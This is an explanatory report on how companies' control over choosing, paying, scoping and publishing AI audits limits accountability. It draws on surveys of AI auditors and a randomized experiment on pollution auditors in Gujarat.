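# How audited companies' power over their auditors affects AI accountability

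## What an audit is and what the audited company can control

In an AI audit, people who did not build a particular AI system assess it against stated expectations so that others can hold someone to account. The system may be software that ranks job applicants, a facial recognition product, an algorithm that determines who sees an advertisement, or a general-purpose language model. Regulators, consultancies, law firms, university researchers, journalists and campaign groups all conduct these audits. Audits are routine in finance, health care and food safety but recent in AI, where few rules establish who may conduct one, what an auditor is entitled to see, or what a company must do with the findings.

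Where such rules are missing, the company under audit often decides these things itself. It may pick the auditor, write the contract, choose which product and data to show, and read the report before anyone else does. The company, or its system, is usually called the audit target. Two papers bear closely on how much accountability is possible when the company has this control. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares audit systems across industries to see what designers of AI audits could learn from them. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reviews audits by academics and others and looks for evidence that those audits changed anything.

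### Audits and accountability

Birhane and colleagues set four conditions for calling an assessment an audit. First, it must be independent, but the assessors only have to be separate from the team that engineered the system, so another department of the same company can qualify. Second, it must have an identified target. A hypothetical model trained for a paper does not count, but a stand-in for a real product may. For example, one audit of the exam-monitoring product Proctorio tested OpenCV, the open-source image software that Proctorio uses. Third, it must compare the system with stated expectations, which can be as loose as a list of AI principles or as exact as the four-fifths rule in US hiring. Under that rule, it is a warning sign when one group's selection rate falls below 80% of the most successful group's. Fourth, it must aim, openly or implicitly, at accountability. This excludes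 much academic work on fairness, which studies bias in the abstract without aiming to judge anyone.

Other writers define "audit" differently. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) reserves the word for assessments in which the auditor has formal access to the system and reaches a definite result, such as pass or fail. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) discuss "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They want auditors to examine a developer's records, practices and claims as well as its models, and to provide assurance, which is justified confidence that the claims are accurate. Assurance overlaps with accountability but is not the same, because an audit may satisfy a customer who is deciding whether to buy a system and still do nothing for a person the system has harmed.

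Accountability has a fairly exact meaning in political science. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) describes it as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a court, a parliament, a regulator or a journalist. The consequences can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as bad publicity, and the forum need not impose them itself. An audit office, for example, exposes waste and leaves parliament to put pressure on the minister. If no consequences are possible, on Bovens's account, the actor is merely supplying information. He also considers transparency a precondition of accountability but not enough to establish it, because publishing something does not ensure that any particular body will scrutinise it.

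Suppose a consultancy finds that a hiring product rejects disabled applicants at an unusually high rate, but its contract lets it tell only the vendor. The vendor learns of the problem and may fix it. *Accountability Capture* (2025), which uses Bovens's model, distinguishes accountability that laws and regulators impose from accountability that organisations set up to understand their own systems. A private report can serve that internal purpose well. But a regulator who doesn't know about the finding cannot ask about it, employers keep buying the product, and the applicants have no evidence to take to court.

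Publishing the report would help only if somebody were able and willing to act on it. Birhane and colleagues observe that companies can easily ignore auditors who have no formal standing. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) holds that being harmed by blameworthy conduct is almost always enough to make someone a member of the forum. But Raji and colleagues point out that organisations rarely disclose clearly that they are using an algorithm, so the people with the strongest claim to an explanation may be the last to learn of the report.

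### Who counts as an outsider

Auditors conventionally sort audits into three types, which Raji and colleagues apply to AI. In a first-party audit, a company audits its own products, which is roughly what many corporate AI ethics teams do. In a second-party audit, the other party to a contract, or someone it hires, does the audit, as when a public agency has a system tested for bias before buying it. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent body takes on the specific task of auditing, usually under standards fixed in advance. Their examples of third-party auditors include a regulator, the US Food and Drug Administration, which examines a medical AI tool before it reaches the market, and Business for Social Responsibility, a non-profit that Facebook hired in 2018 to assess the human rights effects of its entry into Myanmar.

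The Myanmar example shows that the vocabulary is unsettled. Birhane and colleagues call auditors internal if they have a contract with the audit target and external if they don't. Business for Social Responsibility had a contract, so by this test it was internal. So are the "independent auditors" that the largest platforms must engage under the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms. Raji and colleagues also base their internal-external distinction on employment or contract, but they warn that a hired consultant might pass as "third party" without providing external oversight. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on EU audit law, uses the numbered labels but moves hired contractors into the second category.

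| Who does the work | Raji and colleagues | Birhane and colleagues | *Addressing the regulatory gap* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own staff | First party | Internal auditor | First party |
| A consultancy that the company hires to audit it | Can be third party, though the contract makes it internal oversight | Internal auditor | Second party |
| Journalists or researchers with no contract | External oversight, not conventionally an audit | External auditor | Third party |

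The bottom row matters as much as the middle one because some of the best-known findings about biased AI came from people no company had hired. Their work counts as auditing under the broader definition used by Birhane and colleagues, but not under some narrower ones.

Describing an audit by how it came about causes less confusion. In a commissioned audit, the audited company arranges the work under contract and usually pays for it. An uninvited audit goes ahead without the company's agreement, using public data, access the auditor has bought, or data donated by users. In an invited evaluation, a developer of large AI models agrees to let an outside body test them, with or without payment. Some of these testers are embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access to its internal systems and staff. None of these names implies that the auditor is independent, because independence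 depends on the terms under which the auditor works.

### Five decisions

Raji and colleagues divide the design of an audit system into five features. The first is how the system identifies targets and sets the scope of the audit, meaning the questions, systems and period it covers. Two others concern the auditor: independence from interested parties, and privileges such as access to records and protection against retaliation. The remaining two are professional standards, including accreditation and rules about methods, and what auditors, targets or others must do after the audit, such as disclose the results.

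Those are features of a whole system. For a single audit they translate into decisions that somebody has to make, with one adjustment at each end of the process. Professional standards come from outside any one audit, and where they are weak the parties have more freedom over everything else. Action after the audit, on the other hand, splits in two, since a company may allow publication and then do nothing, or repair a fault and keep the report secret. That leaves five decisions, which examples from Raji and colleagues illustrate:

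1. What the auditor examines. Pymetrics, a vendor of software for screening job candidates, helped to frame the questions that its auditors would ask.
2. Who chooses and pays the auditor. The European Commission's proposal for the Digital Services Act called auditors "independent" although the platforms themselves would select and pay them.
3. What the auditor may see. The audit of HireVue, which sells software for assessing job interviews, covered the documentation of a single assessment and included no independent test of the company's data or models.
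4. What the auditor may publish. HireVue made people sign a non-disclosure agreement, a contract that forbids someone to reveal specified information, before they could read the results.
5. What happens afterwards. Facebook gave assurances that it would stop discriminating in job and housing advertisements, and repeated audits revealed that it had not.

Companies can control publication to varying degrees. A company may have a right of pre-publication review, which lets it read a report before release and sometimes change or delay it. It may ask for redaction, the removal of material from the public version. Or it may leave the report unchanged and describe the findings in its own publicity. Audit washing is the use of a weak or narrow audit to make a system look sound, and even a well-conducted audit can be used this way. The facial recognition company Clearview AI advertised perfect accuracy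 across demographic groups, citing a test method of the American Civil Liberties Union. Raji and colleagues note that the main legal complaint against the company concerned how it had collected people's faces, so accuracy had no bearing on it.

Their central warning is that if the target selects and pays the auditor, sets the scope and the access, and the audit need have few consequences, a third-party audit may be "functionally indistinguishable from first-party audit". An internal review is a weak check because management picks the question, employs the reviewers, controls the files and receives the report. A contract with an outside firm can reproduce all of these conditions. The reviewers have a different employer, but they still depend on the company for this job and perhaps for the next.

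The warning is conditional and does not mean that any payment from the target spoils an audit. In the audit systems that Raji and colleagues surveyed in other industries, targets often choose and pay their auditors, but in all such cases an accreditation scheme governs who may do the work. They also concede that the five features may interact. Access, for instance, might matter only when the auditor is also independent. They see a place for internal audits, which can find faults early, but object to relying on them alone.

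Developers of the most advanced AI systems still had power over their assessors at the start of 2026. Brundage and colleagues report that when developers let outsiders use non-public information, they usually do so under one-off contracts that the public rarely sees, and that developers "can substantially influence the timing, scope, and publication" of the resulting assessments.

An uninvited auditor escapes most of this control, because the company does not edit the questions or the report. But the company can still refuse to provide data, close the auditor's accounts or threaten to sue. Facebook, for example, sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers who were studying how it delivers advertisements. The usual proposed remedy is a safe harbour, a promise or law that protects good-faith researchers from lawsuits and account bans. Birhane and colleagues see a different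 weakness in each kind of auditing. Internal auditors get access earlier and see more but may be unable to report freely, while external auditors can report freely but see the system only from outside.

### When a company has good reason to set limits

Some limits on auditors are justified. The records an auditor wants may hold personal data about users or job applicants, who never agreed to let a stranger read them. Limits can also protect trade secrets. A model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, are expensive to produce and easy to copy once they leak. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, list further risks. Evaluators who can retrain a model and study its safety filters learn how to get past them, which would help an attacker. Even the probabilities a model assigns to possible next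 words can reveal parts of its design. An evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another, and supervising visitors takes up staff time.

Publication also carries risks. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, cites a Canadian counterpart that argues for maximum transparency but makes an exception for "selective disclosure", which means withholding material such as test data on chemical or biological hazards. Auditors also have secrets to keep, as *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues at length. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, keeps a set of its test tasks entirely private and checks whether models' scores on those match their scores on the rest.

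Experts disagree about how much secrecy these grounds justify. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, recommends that assessors receive "only the minimum information necessary" and sign confidentiality agreements. The principle is reasonable, but if the developer alone judges what is necessary, it can use the principle to justify almost any refusal. Raji and colleagues argue that having secrets is not in itself a reason to keep auditors out, because every audit system they surveyed gives auditors some route to confidential information. Charnock and colleagues think that companies can probably manage the risks with tools already common elsewhere, such as temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and interfaces that let a tester analyse a model without obtaining a copy. They admit that some of the more ambitious privacy technology is still too slow or cumbersome for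 reliable use at scale. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, takes a similar view and advises against letting security concerns impede safety-critical evaluation.

A sensible test is proportionality. A limit passes if it protects a real interest of this kind and restricts the auditor no more than that interest requires. Refusing all access to a face recognition model to protect its code would fail, because a less restrictive method exists. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tests such models through an interface, and the vendors keep the models. Audit reports allow a similar compromise. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the public a summary or redacted version and giving the full text to the company's board, its executives and in some cases a regulator. At least one body with power over the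 company could then read everything.

SecureBio applies the test to redaction. Developers see its reports before release and may identify confidential business information for removal, but they cannot remove results for being unfavourable. SecureBio also tells readers whether the cuts materially affect its conclusions. Under terms like these, a developer could ask an evaluator to leave out the exact wording that defeats a safety filter because publishing it would help attackers, but could not use that reason to withhold how often the filter failed unless the figure would help them too.

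## What a survey of AI audits found about power and results

Birhane and colleagues made the broadest attempt so far to find out whether a company's power over an audit affects what the audit achieves. They collected 341 academic papers on AI auditing, published from 2018 to 2022, and compared them with audits by journalists, campaigners, regulators, lawyers and consultants. They concluded that an auditor's relationships with the company and with the people affected shape the results more than method or timing does. The evidence is weaker than the sample size suggests, because most of their findings about results come from a much smaller set of examples outside universities.

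### The academic papers

The team found about two-thirds of the papers by going through the proceedings of computing conferences by hand. They found the rest by searching titles in two large libraries of computing papers for six words, including "audit", "bias" and "assurance". When a word returned more than 500 papers from the larger library, they looked only at the 500 the search engine ranked most relevant. They did not search general journals such as *Science* and *Nature*, or journals in economics and sociology, so the sample shows how computing researchers audit, rather than academics in general.

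They then sorted the papers by what each one examined. Product audits test a deployed product or its underlying model or algorithm, such as YouTube's moderation of comments. Data audits examine the datasets that developers use to train or test models. Ecosystem audits look at the people and institutions around a system. In one, researchers held workshops on child welfare algorithms with front-line staff and affected families. The last group, which they call meta-commentary, proposes auditing methods or criticises auditing itself.

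To get a rough measure of what the researchers were aiming at, the team counted words in the 337 abstracts they had.

| Type of paper | Abstracts | Mention "accountability" or "accountable" | Mention "bias" or "biased" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product audit | 212 | 29 (14%) | 69 (33%) |
| Data audit | 46 | 4 (9%) | 18 (39%) |
| Ecosystem audit | 15 | 5 (33.3%) | 2 (13%) |
| Meta-commentary | 64 | 18 (28%) | 10 (16%) |

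The gap between 14% and 33.3% depends on a few papers, since the second figure is five out of fifteen and would have been 20% with two fewer mentions. Whether an abstract mentions "accountability" is also a poor measure of whether the study aims for it. The sample included only papers that pursued accountability, openly or implicitly, so a study whose abstract omits the word may still be meant to lead to consequences.

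The team read the papers and found that academic product audits seldom came with demands for concrete change. Many prominent ones were collaborations between universities and large technology companies, usually about the companies' own systems and datasets, and affected people often had no part in them. Ecosystem audits more often used interviews, workshops or similar methods (these appear in six of the 15 abstracts, compared with 13 of the 212 for product audits), and more often came with an expectation that something would change afterwards.

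It was often unclear whether an academic audit had changed anything, but some had clear effects. The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset for training image recognition, withdrew it after an audit, and companies improved their facial analysis products after Gender Shades, an audit published without their consent. Birhane and colleagues noticed that the academic audits with the most visible effects tended to name their targets publicly and to attract reporters, activists or regulators.

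### Results by profession

Outside universities, the survey covered selected examples rather than a full collection: two news organisations, six civil society groups, two government bodies, three law firms, three consultancies, and reports on Google and Facebook. It drew on websites, audit reports and news coverage, and it defined impact broadly enough to include press attention to a neglected harm as well as fines and redesigned algorithms.

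| Who audits | Whom the work mainly serves | Results that Birhane and colleagues report |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | The public | New legislation, changes at large companies, a US settlement over Facebook's housing advertisements |
| Civil society groups | People the system harms | Lawsuits, moratoriums, bans, press coverage |
| Government bodies | The state, as enforcer or standard-setter | Fines, influence on standards |
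| Law firms | Either affected people or the firm's corporate and public clients | Withdrawn government algorithms in one case, little visible in the others |
| Consultancies | The companies and agencies that hire them | Mostly unclear or unstated |
| Corporate reports | The company, sometimes under outside pressure | Some changes to product design, promises of further change |
| Universities | Mixed | Often unclear, with occasional reforms |

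They judge journalism the most effective of these. But differences within a profession may matter more than differences between professions. Among government bodies, the UK Information Commissioner's Office can fine companies for misusing personal data, and it fined TikTok £12.7 million over its use of children's data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has shaped how American officials discuss AI risk, but it cannot make anyone follow its guidance.

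The law firms differ mainly in whom they work for. Foxglove, a British non-profit, often acts with content moderators, warehouse workers and gig workers. It interviews people, checks whether systems comply with the law, and combines legal challenges with petitions and public campaigns. Birhane and colleagues credit it with helping to overturn the algorithm that the exam regulator Ofqual used to set A-level grades, halt the Home Office's system for sorting visa applications, and force the government to disclose its health data contracts with technology companies.

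Luminos.Law, an American firm, advertises that its clients include some of the largest US corporations, and it markets much of its audit work as "privileged and confidential". Legal privilege generally lets a client keep its communications with its lawyers out of court, so a company can learn about a fault without giving the evidence to anyone who might sue. The firm's public output includes guidance on standards, a bias calculator and an audit of an open-source language model, but the team found no evident effect of these on practice. AWO, the third firm, falls between the other two. It is a business, but many of the clients who recommend it are charities and universities.

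### Why relationships might matter most

On this evidence, Birhane and colleagues argue that better measurement alone is unlikely to produce much accountability. Auditors who answer to affected people have reason to look for the harm those people report, publish what they find and press for a remedy, while auditors who answer to the company have reason to define the job as the company would like. Before testing starts, the choice of target, the kind of harm examined and the demands attached to the findings may already have determined how much the audit can achieve.

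Both internal and external audits can fail, so the survey does not conclude that external audits always work better. Early access helps internal auditors little if the company censors their report, retaliates against them or fails to act. External auditors are free to publish, but the company can ignore them, dispute their methods or attack them. Rules on reporting to outsiders and on auditors' conduct would most help auditors under contract, while outsiders need data and legal protection.

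The survey's own examples are partly at odds with its claim that the type of auditor is secondary. Outside universities, nearly all the striking results came from auditors who had no contract with the organization they audited, while the results of contracted auditors were mostly not visible. But many academics also had no contract, and their audits achieved little that anyone could see. Independence from the audited company may help without being enough.

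### How far the comparison supports the argument

Most of the non-academic auditors are well known, some because they succeeded. The review does not count investigations that led nowhere, so it cannot give a success rate for any profession. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025), summarising the review, describes these audits as often leading to significant sanctions and changes, but a handful of prominent cases can show only that such outcomes happen, not how often.

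Much of the evidence about results also comes from the auditors themselves. The team relied mainly on Foxglove's own website to describe its work, and a campaigning organisation has reason to advertise its victories. Some entries also overstate the results reported in the documents they cite. Birhane and colleagues list a £17 million fine against Clearview AI, but the fine was only provisional in the notice they cite. They write that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, won a student's lawsuit against Proctorio, but according to the group's own page, the lawsuit was about copyright claims and ended in a settlement. The overall pattern remains despite these errors, but they all make outsiders' results look firmer than they were.

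The bias is probably in the opposite direction for private audits. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) points out that a thorough audit before release may lead a company to fix a fault that the public never hears about. Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. That case is known because it reached the press in 2018, but the number of similar cases that stayed private is unknown. Google also assessed its celebrity recognition service with Business for Social Responsibility before release, and the assessment influenced the product's design.

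So "unclear" in the table does not mean "none". Private repairs may improve products, but they do not meet Bovens's definition of accountability.

Foxglove serves different people from Luminos.Law, but it also publicises its work, goes to court and picks its own opponents, and any of these differences could explain its results. Its three best-known successes were all against the British government, which has to defend its decisions in court and before voters, so they are weak evidence of how well the same tactics would work against a private company.

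The Facebook settlement is a more relevant example, but credit for it is hard to assign. In 2022 the US Department of Justice required the company to stop using a tool that helped advertisers find audiences for housing advertisements. Birhane and colleagues count this as a result of journalism. But academic researchers had also audited the tool, and *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) notes that they found demographic bias persisting despite an earlier settlement in 2019. Journalists, academics and government lawyers all contributed to the outcome, though only the lawyers could compel the company to act.

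An audit can also hold its target to account when the target cooperates. *Can AI be Auditable?* describes audits of an algorithm that DUO, the Dutch agency for student finance, used to administer student grants. DUO supplied data and documentation, the outside auditors found that the algorithm had discriminated, and affected people obtained redress. Here again, though, the target was a public body, and it acted amid public concern about fairness.

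A fairer test would follow similar audits of similar companies from the start and record what happened to every recommendation, including those that failed. Without such a test, the comparison supports only the conclusion that audits done for the audited company leave little that outsiders can use, and that the best-documented changes came when publicity or legal force backed the findings. It cannot show how much of the difference comes from the auditor's relationships.

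### What auditors say about their own work

A survey of auditors provides an inside view of the contracts, which the review could cover only from outside. For *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) listed 438 people at 189 organisations involved in AI auditing or related work. They received 152 survey responses, 56 from people who had taken part in an audit, and interviewed leading figures in the field.

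Companies can prevent an audit by refusing to undergo one. Auditors said their two biggest obstacles were cost and companies' unwillingness to be audited at all. Several interviewees attributed this reluctance to lawyers, who feared that a company would be easier to sue if it knew about discrimination in its products.

When audits went ahead, auditors had little control over what followed. Of the 43 who answered questions about unmet needs, 28 (65%) lacked a commitment from the company to address problems within a set time, and 23 (53%) could not require changes before release. About 80% of the auditors had at least once recommended changes that nobody implemented.

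Publication was rarer still. When Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, seven supplied any documentation and only four linked to results. Several said client confidentiality prevented it. Yet 82% of respondents thought the law should require at least some disclosure. Cathy O'Neil, who runs the consultancy ORCAA, said she could not demand disclosure because clients "simply won't hire me". Here the company's power to choose its auditor gives it power over publication even before anyone drafts a contract. Publishing does not seem to have hurt auditors' standing with their peers, since everyone whom several respondents named as among the best had published at least one audit.

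Access also varied with auditors' relationship to the company. None of the in-house auditors reported lacking the data or technical access they needed, but 58% of contractors and half of the auditors without a contract did.

Among all respondents, 89% agreed that companies act on ethical problems in AI only under public pressure. These are the beliefs of experienced people, and no one checked them by measuring companies' behaviour. The groups are small (16 contractors and 11 auditors with no contract), and most respondents were American. But the contractors' answers make it harder to dismiss the review's account of commissioned audits as outsiders' suspicion.

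Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, studied the same problem through the software, guides and databases that auditors use. They classified 390 of these tools and interviewed 35 practitioners from technology companies, universities, government, newsrooms and non-profits. Around 190 tools helped to set standards and around 120 helped to measure a system's performance. About 45 helped auditors discover harms, 14 supported campaigning and two helped to communicate results. Auditors therefore have many tools for measuring a system's performance but very few for getting someone to act on the results.

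Interviewees repeatedly raised companies' control over access. Companies had built three-quarters of the tools that give auditors controlled access to models or data, while most of the tools for gathering data independently came from non-profits, universities and government agencies. One auditor complained that companies usually admit people "who are willing to say nice things" about the technology. Others objected that applying for access often means telling the company in advance what they intend to test, which gives it a chance to prepare. A journalist called inside access a potential "trap", because the view from inside can be narrow, while a system's outputs show its effects on people directly. Working from outside was also difficult, and the same journalist described needing extensive legal advice before launching even one data-collection tool.

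Because these studies share authors, they support one another less than the same number of independent studies would. The same five people wrote the review and the tools study, and one of them, Inioluwa Deborah Raji, also co-wrote the survey of auditors and *Outsider Oversight*. The tools study recruited its interviewees through the team's professional contacts, so it is good evidence of the problems auditors meet but not of how common those problems are.

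### Newer surveys

*The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (2024), based on interviews with 34 people in seven countries, offers independent support. It finds that private-sector ethics audits tend to lack strong involvement of affected people, reporting to outsiders, and any measurement of success. The missing measurement helps to explain why a reviewer searching for results finds so few, since the auditors may not know the results themselves.

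No later survey appears to have repeated the comparison of results across professions. Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2024), in *WEIRD Audits?*, reviewed 176 academic audits of online platforms published up to the end of 2024, but they recorded the audits' topics, methods and places, not their consequences. They found that researchers concentrate on a few platforms, on Western countries, especially the United States, and on English-language material. A company may therefore escape uninvited scrutiny because its users speak a language other than English or because its products are not open to the public. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, likewise map what evaluations by developers and outsiders cover, not what the evaluations change.

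Some academics have tried the closer alliance with affected people that Birhane and colleagues recommend. *FairFare* (2025) describes 18 months of work with a Colorado labour union that had failed to get a law on transparency in ride-hailing work through the state legislature. The union helped the researchers decide what to investigate and how, and together they built a tool that gathers trip data from drivers. Organisers now use the tool in their campaigns, so the findings have a ready audience outside the companies. The companies can still reject the findings unless a legislature or a court intervenes.

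## An experiment on who chooses and pays the auditor

The surveys of AI auditing could not isolate the effect of working for the company under audit. An experiment can get closer by changing the auditors' terms at randomly chosen companies and leaving the rest alone. The best evidence of this kind comes from a two-year trial at 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

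### How plants bought their audits

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Plants like those in the experiment hired and paid private firms to do the audits. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and boiler smoke, and sent a report in a fixed format to the plant and the regulator.

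The scheme had strong safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off a firm that filed false reports. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years running. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the trial, cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were presumably skipping measurements and making up the numbers.

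### The new terms

The researchers chose 233 plants at random for a new system and left 240 under the old one. Each plant in the new system had to accept an auditor the researchers picked at random. The auditor earned a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool that the researchers had raised for the study. The fee was enough to cover the cost of the work and leave a modest profit.

Technical staff from engineering colleges then checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors knew the odds of a check but not when one would happen.

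In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more for accuracy. They scored each auditor by taking the gap between the auditor's readings and the repeat measurements, scaling it by how much each pollutant normally varies, and averaging the results for water and air. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average fee at 45,000.

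### What happened to the reports and the pollution

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced checks at plants in the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with repeat measurements in both groups. The pattern was clearest for particulates, the soot and dust in boiler smoke, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. In the old system, auditors reported 7% of plants as over the limit, but 59% were over it in the repeat measurements. Most of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough for a plant to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

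| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to repeat measurements | 19% | 14% |
| How far auditors overstated the share of legal readings, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80% but did not disappear. Auditors in the new system still reported far too many particulate readings just under the limit.

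Some firms worked in both the old and new systems (15 of the 34 in the second year), and these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal when they worked on the new terms. Since more or less the same people wrote both sets of reports, the difference seems to come from who hired them and who might check their work, not just from more honest firms signing up for the new system.

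The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower under the new system than under the old one. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the economists' research network, reports a 28% reduction. Nearly all of the improvement was in wastewater, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system also accounted for part of the gap, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme readings.

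Few plants moved from above the legal limit to below it. The dirtiest plants made the reductions, which Duflo and colleagues attribute to how the regulator enforced the limit. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit. Accurate reports changed a plant's behaviour where the regulator was likely to act on them. Without such a regulator, better auditing might have made the reports truthful without reducing pollution.

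### Four changes in one package

The trial cannot show which change caused the results. Plants in the new system got random assignment of auditors, payment from a central pool and checks all together, and the sample was too small to test each one separately. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that the parts would work alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, those known for leniency would still attract customers. Without checks, auditors could pocket higher fees, and random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of taking measurements.

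Some evidence exists on individual parts of the new system, but none comes from random assignment. Reported pollution in the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when auditors began to be paid for accuracy. Auditors in the old system also seem to have reported more accurately after a recent check, perhaps because they realised they might be checked again. These findings suggest that checking and rewarding accuracy matter regardless of who pays the auditor.

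The trial did not test a central fund that pays auditors whom companies choose, or a regulator that assigns auditors whom companies pay, which limits what reformers can take from it. Gujarat later adopted something like the second arrangement. Since 2015, software has assigned auditors at random and plants have paid a fixed cost. According to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, the new guidelines also require someone to double-check the auditors' work. J-PAL gives no figures on how accurate the audit reports have been since.

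India's national Environment Audit Rules of 2025 also assign auditors at random. But according to Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, the rules do not require anyone to publish the audit reports, and a government officer's findings override the auditor's.

### Evidence from other industries

Raji and colleagues collected studies from several other industries, most of them observational. The studies of how auditors are chosen and paid mostly agree with the Gujarat result, which makes it more persuasive.

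Car owners who can choose their emissions inspector pick lenient ones, and they are less likely to return to a testing station that has failed their car. Inspectors therefore have a reason to pass cars that should fail. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts*, describe how an inspector may test a borderline car repeatedly until it seems to pass, or test a cleaner car in its place. Some latitude helps inspectors avoid failing clean cars, but it also makes favours easy. An AI evaluator who decides which prompts to use and how often to rerun a test has similar latitude.

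A larger study, *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* by Short, Toffel and Hugill, analysed nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid. Some of that gap could reflect real differences in violations, since a supplier with a well-run factory may be more willing to pay for an audit. Duflo and colleagues cite a study that allows a tighter comparison because it covers two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings diverged more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

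An auditor may also be lenient with a client in the hope of selling it other services. The best-known case is the energy company Enron, which paid the accountancy firm Arthur Andersen for both auditing and consulting. Raji and colleagues report a widespread view that these fees, and Andersen's fear of losing a lucrative client, contributed to accounts that overstated profits by $1.5 billion. The US Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created a board to oversee the auditors of public companies.

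Financial auditors tended to do worse work for clients who had signalled that they might buy other services later. Consultants on executive pay recommended higher salaries for chief executives whose companies bought other services from them. But one study found that the prospect of further sales did not harm the quality of independent expert reports for companies facing a takeover.

Evidence on rotating auditors is mixed. Short and colleagues found that auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had visited before, which is a reason to send someone new. But a new auditor knows less, and Raji and colleagues give the example of housing advertisements on a large platform, where understanding the data alone could take an auditor a long time. In US financial auditing, where the law requires lead partners to rotate, one study found few benefits overall, although companies corrected their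 past accounts more often in the first two years after a change.

Gujarat's old system already certified auditors and limited how long a firm could audit one plant. These rules did not prevent the false readings, so the accreditation that other industries rely on may not be enough for AI. Raji and colleagues recommend going further by having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or having a central fund pay the auditor. The New York City and EU proposals at the time did not require either measure.

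### How far the result applies to AI

AI auditors will probably also be more lenient when they depend on the company for work, but the size of the effect in Gujarat may not carry over to them. The Gujarat auditors were reporting compliance that a second measurement could disprove, while pressure on an AI auditor is more likely to affect what is tested and how the conclusions are worded.

Pollution also has a legal limit and a standard way to measure it. A few AI audits are similar. For example, a second auditor with the same data can recalculate whether hiring software meets the four-fifths rule and catch a false answer. But auditors have no comparable number for deciding whether a language model is safe to release, and Brundage and colleagues note that developers' claims about their safeguards are often too vague to verify.

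Repeating the test is also harder with AI. A checker can return to a plant ten days later and test the same plant, even though its emissions vary from day to day. An AI company may have changed its model or the software around it by then, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. The checker would need access to the version the auditor tested, and would need to try equally hard to make it fail. Otherwise a bonus for accuracy would mostly reward auditors for agreeing with the checker.

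*Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) proposes that auditors of add-ons for language models put down a deposit, earn a reward when they side with the consensus and lose money for a wrong verdict. Over 600 simulated rounds, honest auditors prospered and dishonest ones lost nearly everything. This result depends heavily on the assumption that a bribe is always smaller than the auditor's ordinary reward, which almost guarantees that honesty is more profitable. A developer with a valuable product to launch could offer a far larger bribe. The consensus can also be wrong, in which case the scheme rewards auditors for agreeing with a mistake.

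Carbon offsets may be a better comparison than smoke for audits that rest on judgement. Developers of offset projects sell climate benefits as credits and hire the auditors who vouch for those benefits. Cynthia Giles, who co-wrote a study of these audits, argues in Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025) that paid auditors may unconsciously interpret evidence in their client's favour. The certifier Verra objects in *Beyond the Headlines* that the researchers picked 95 of the 2,485 projects on its register, already knowing that those 95 had overstated their credits. That is a fair objection to any estimate of how often audits fail. The cases still show that accredited auditors can approve exaggerated claims, but not that the method of payment was the cause.

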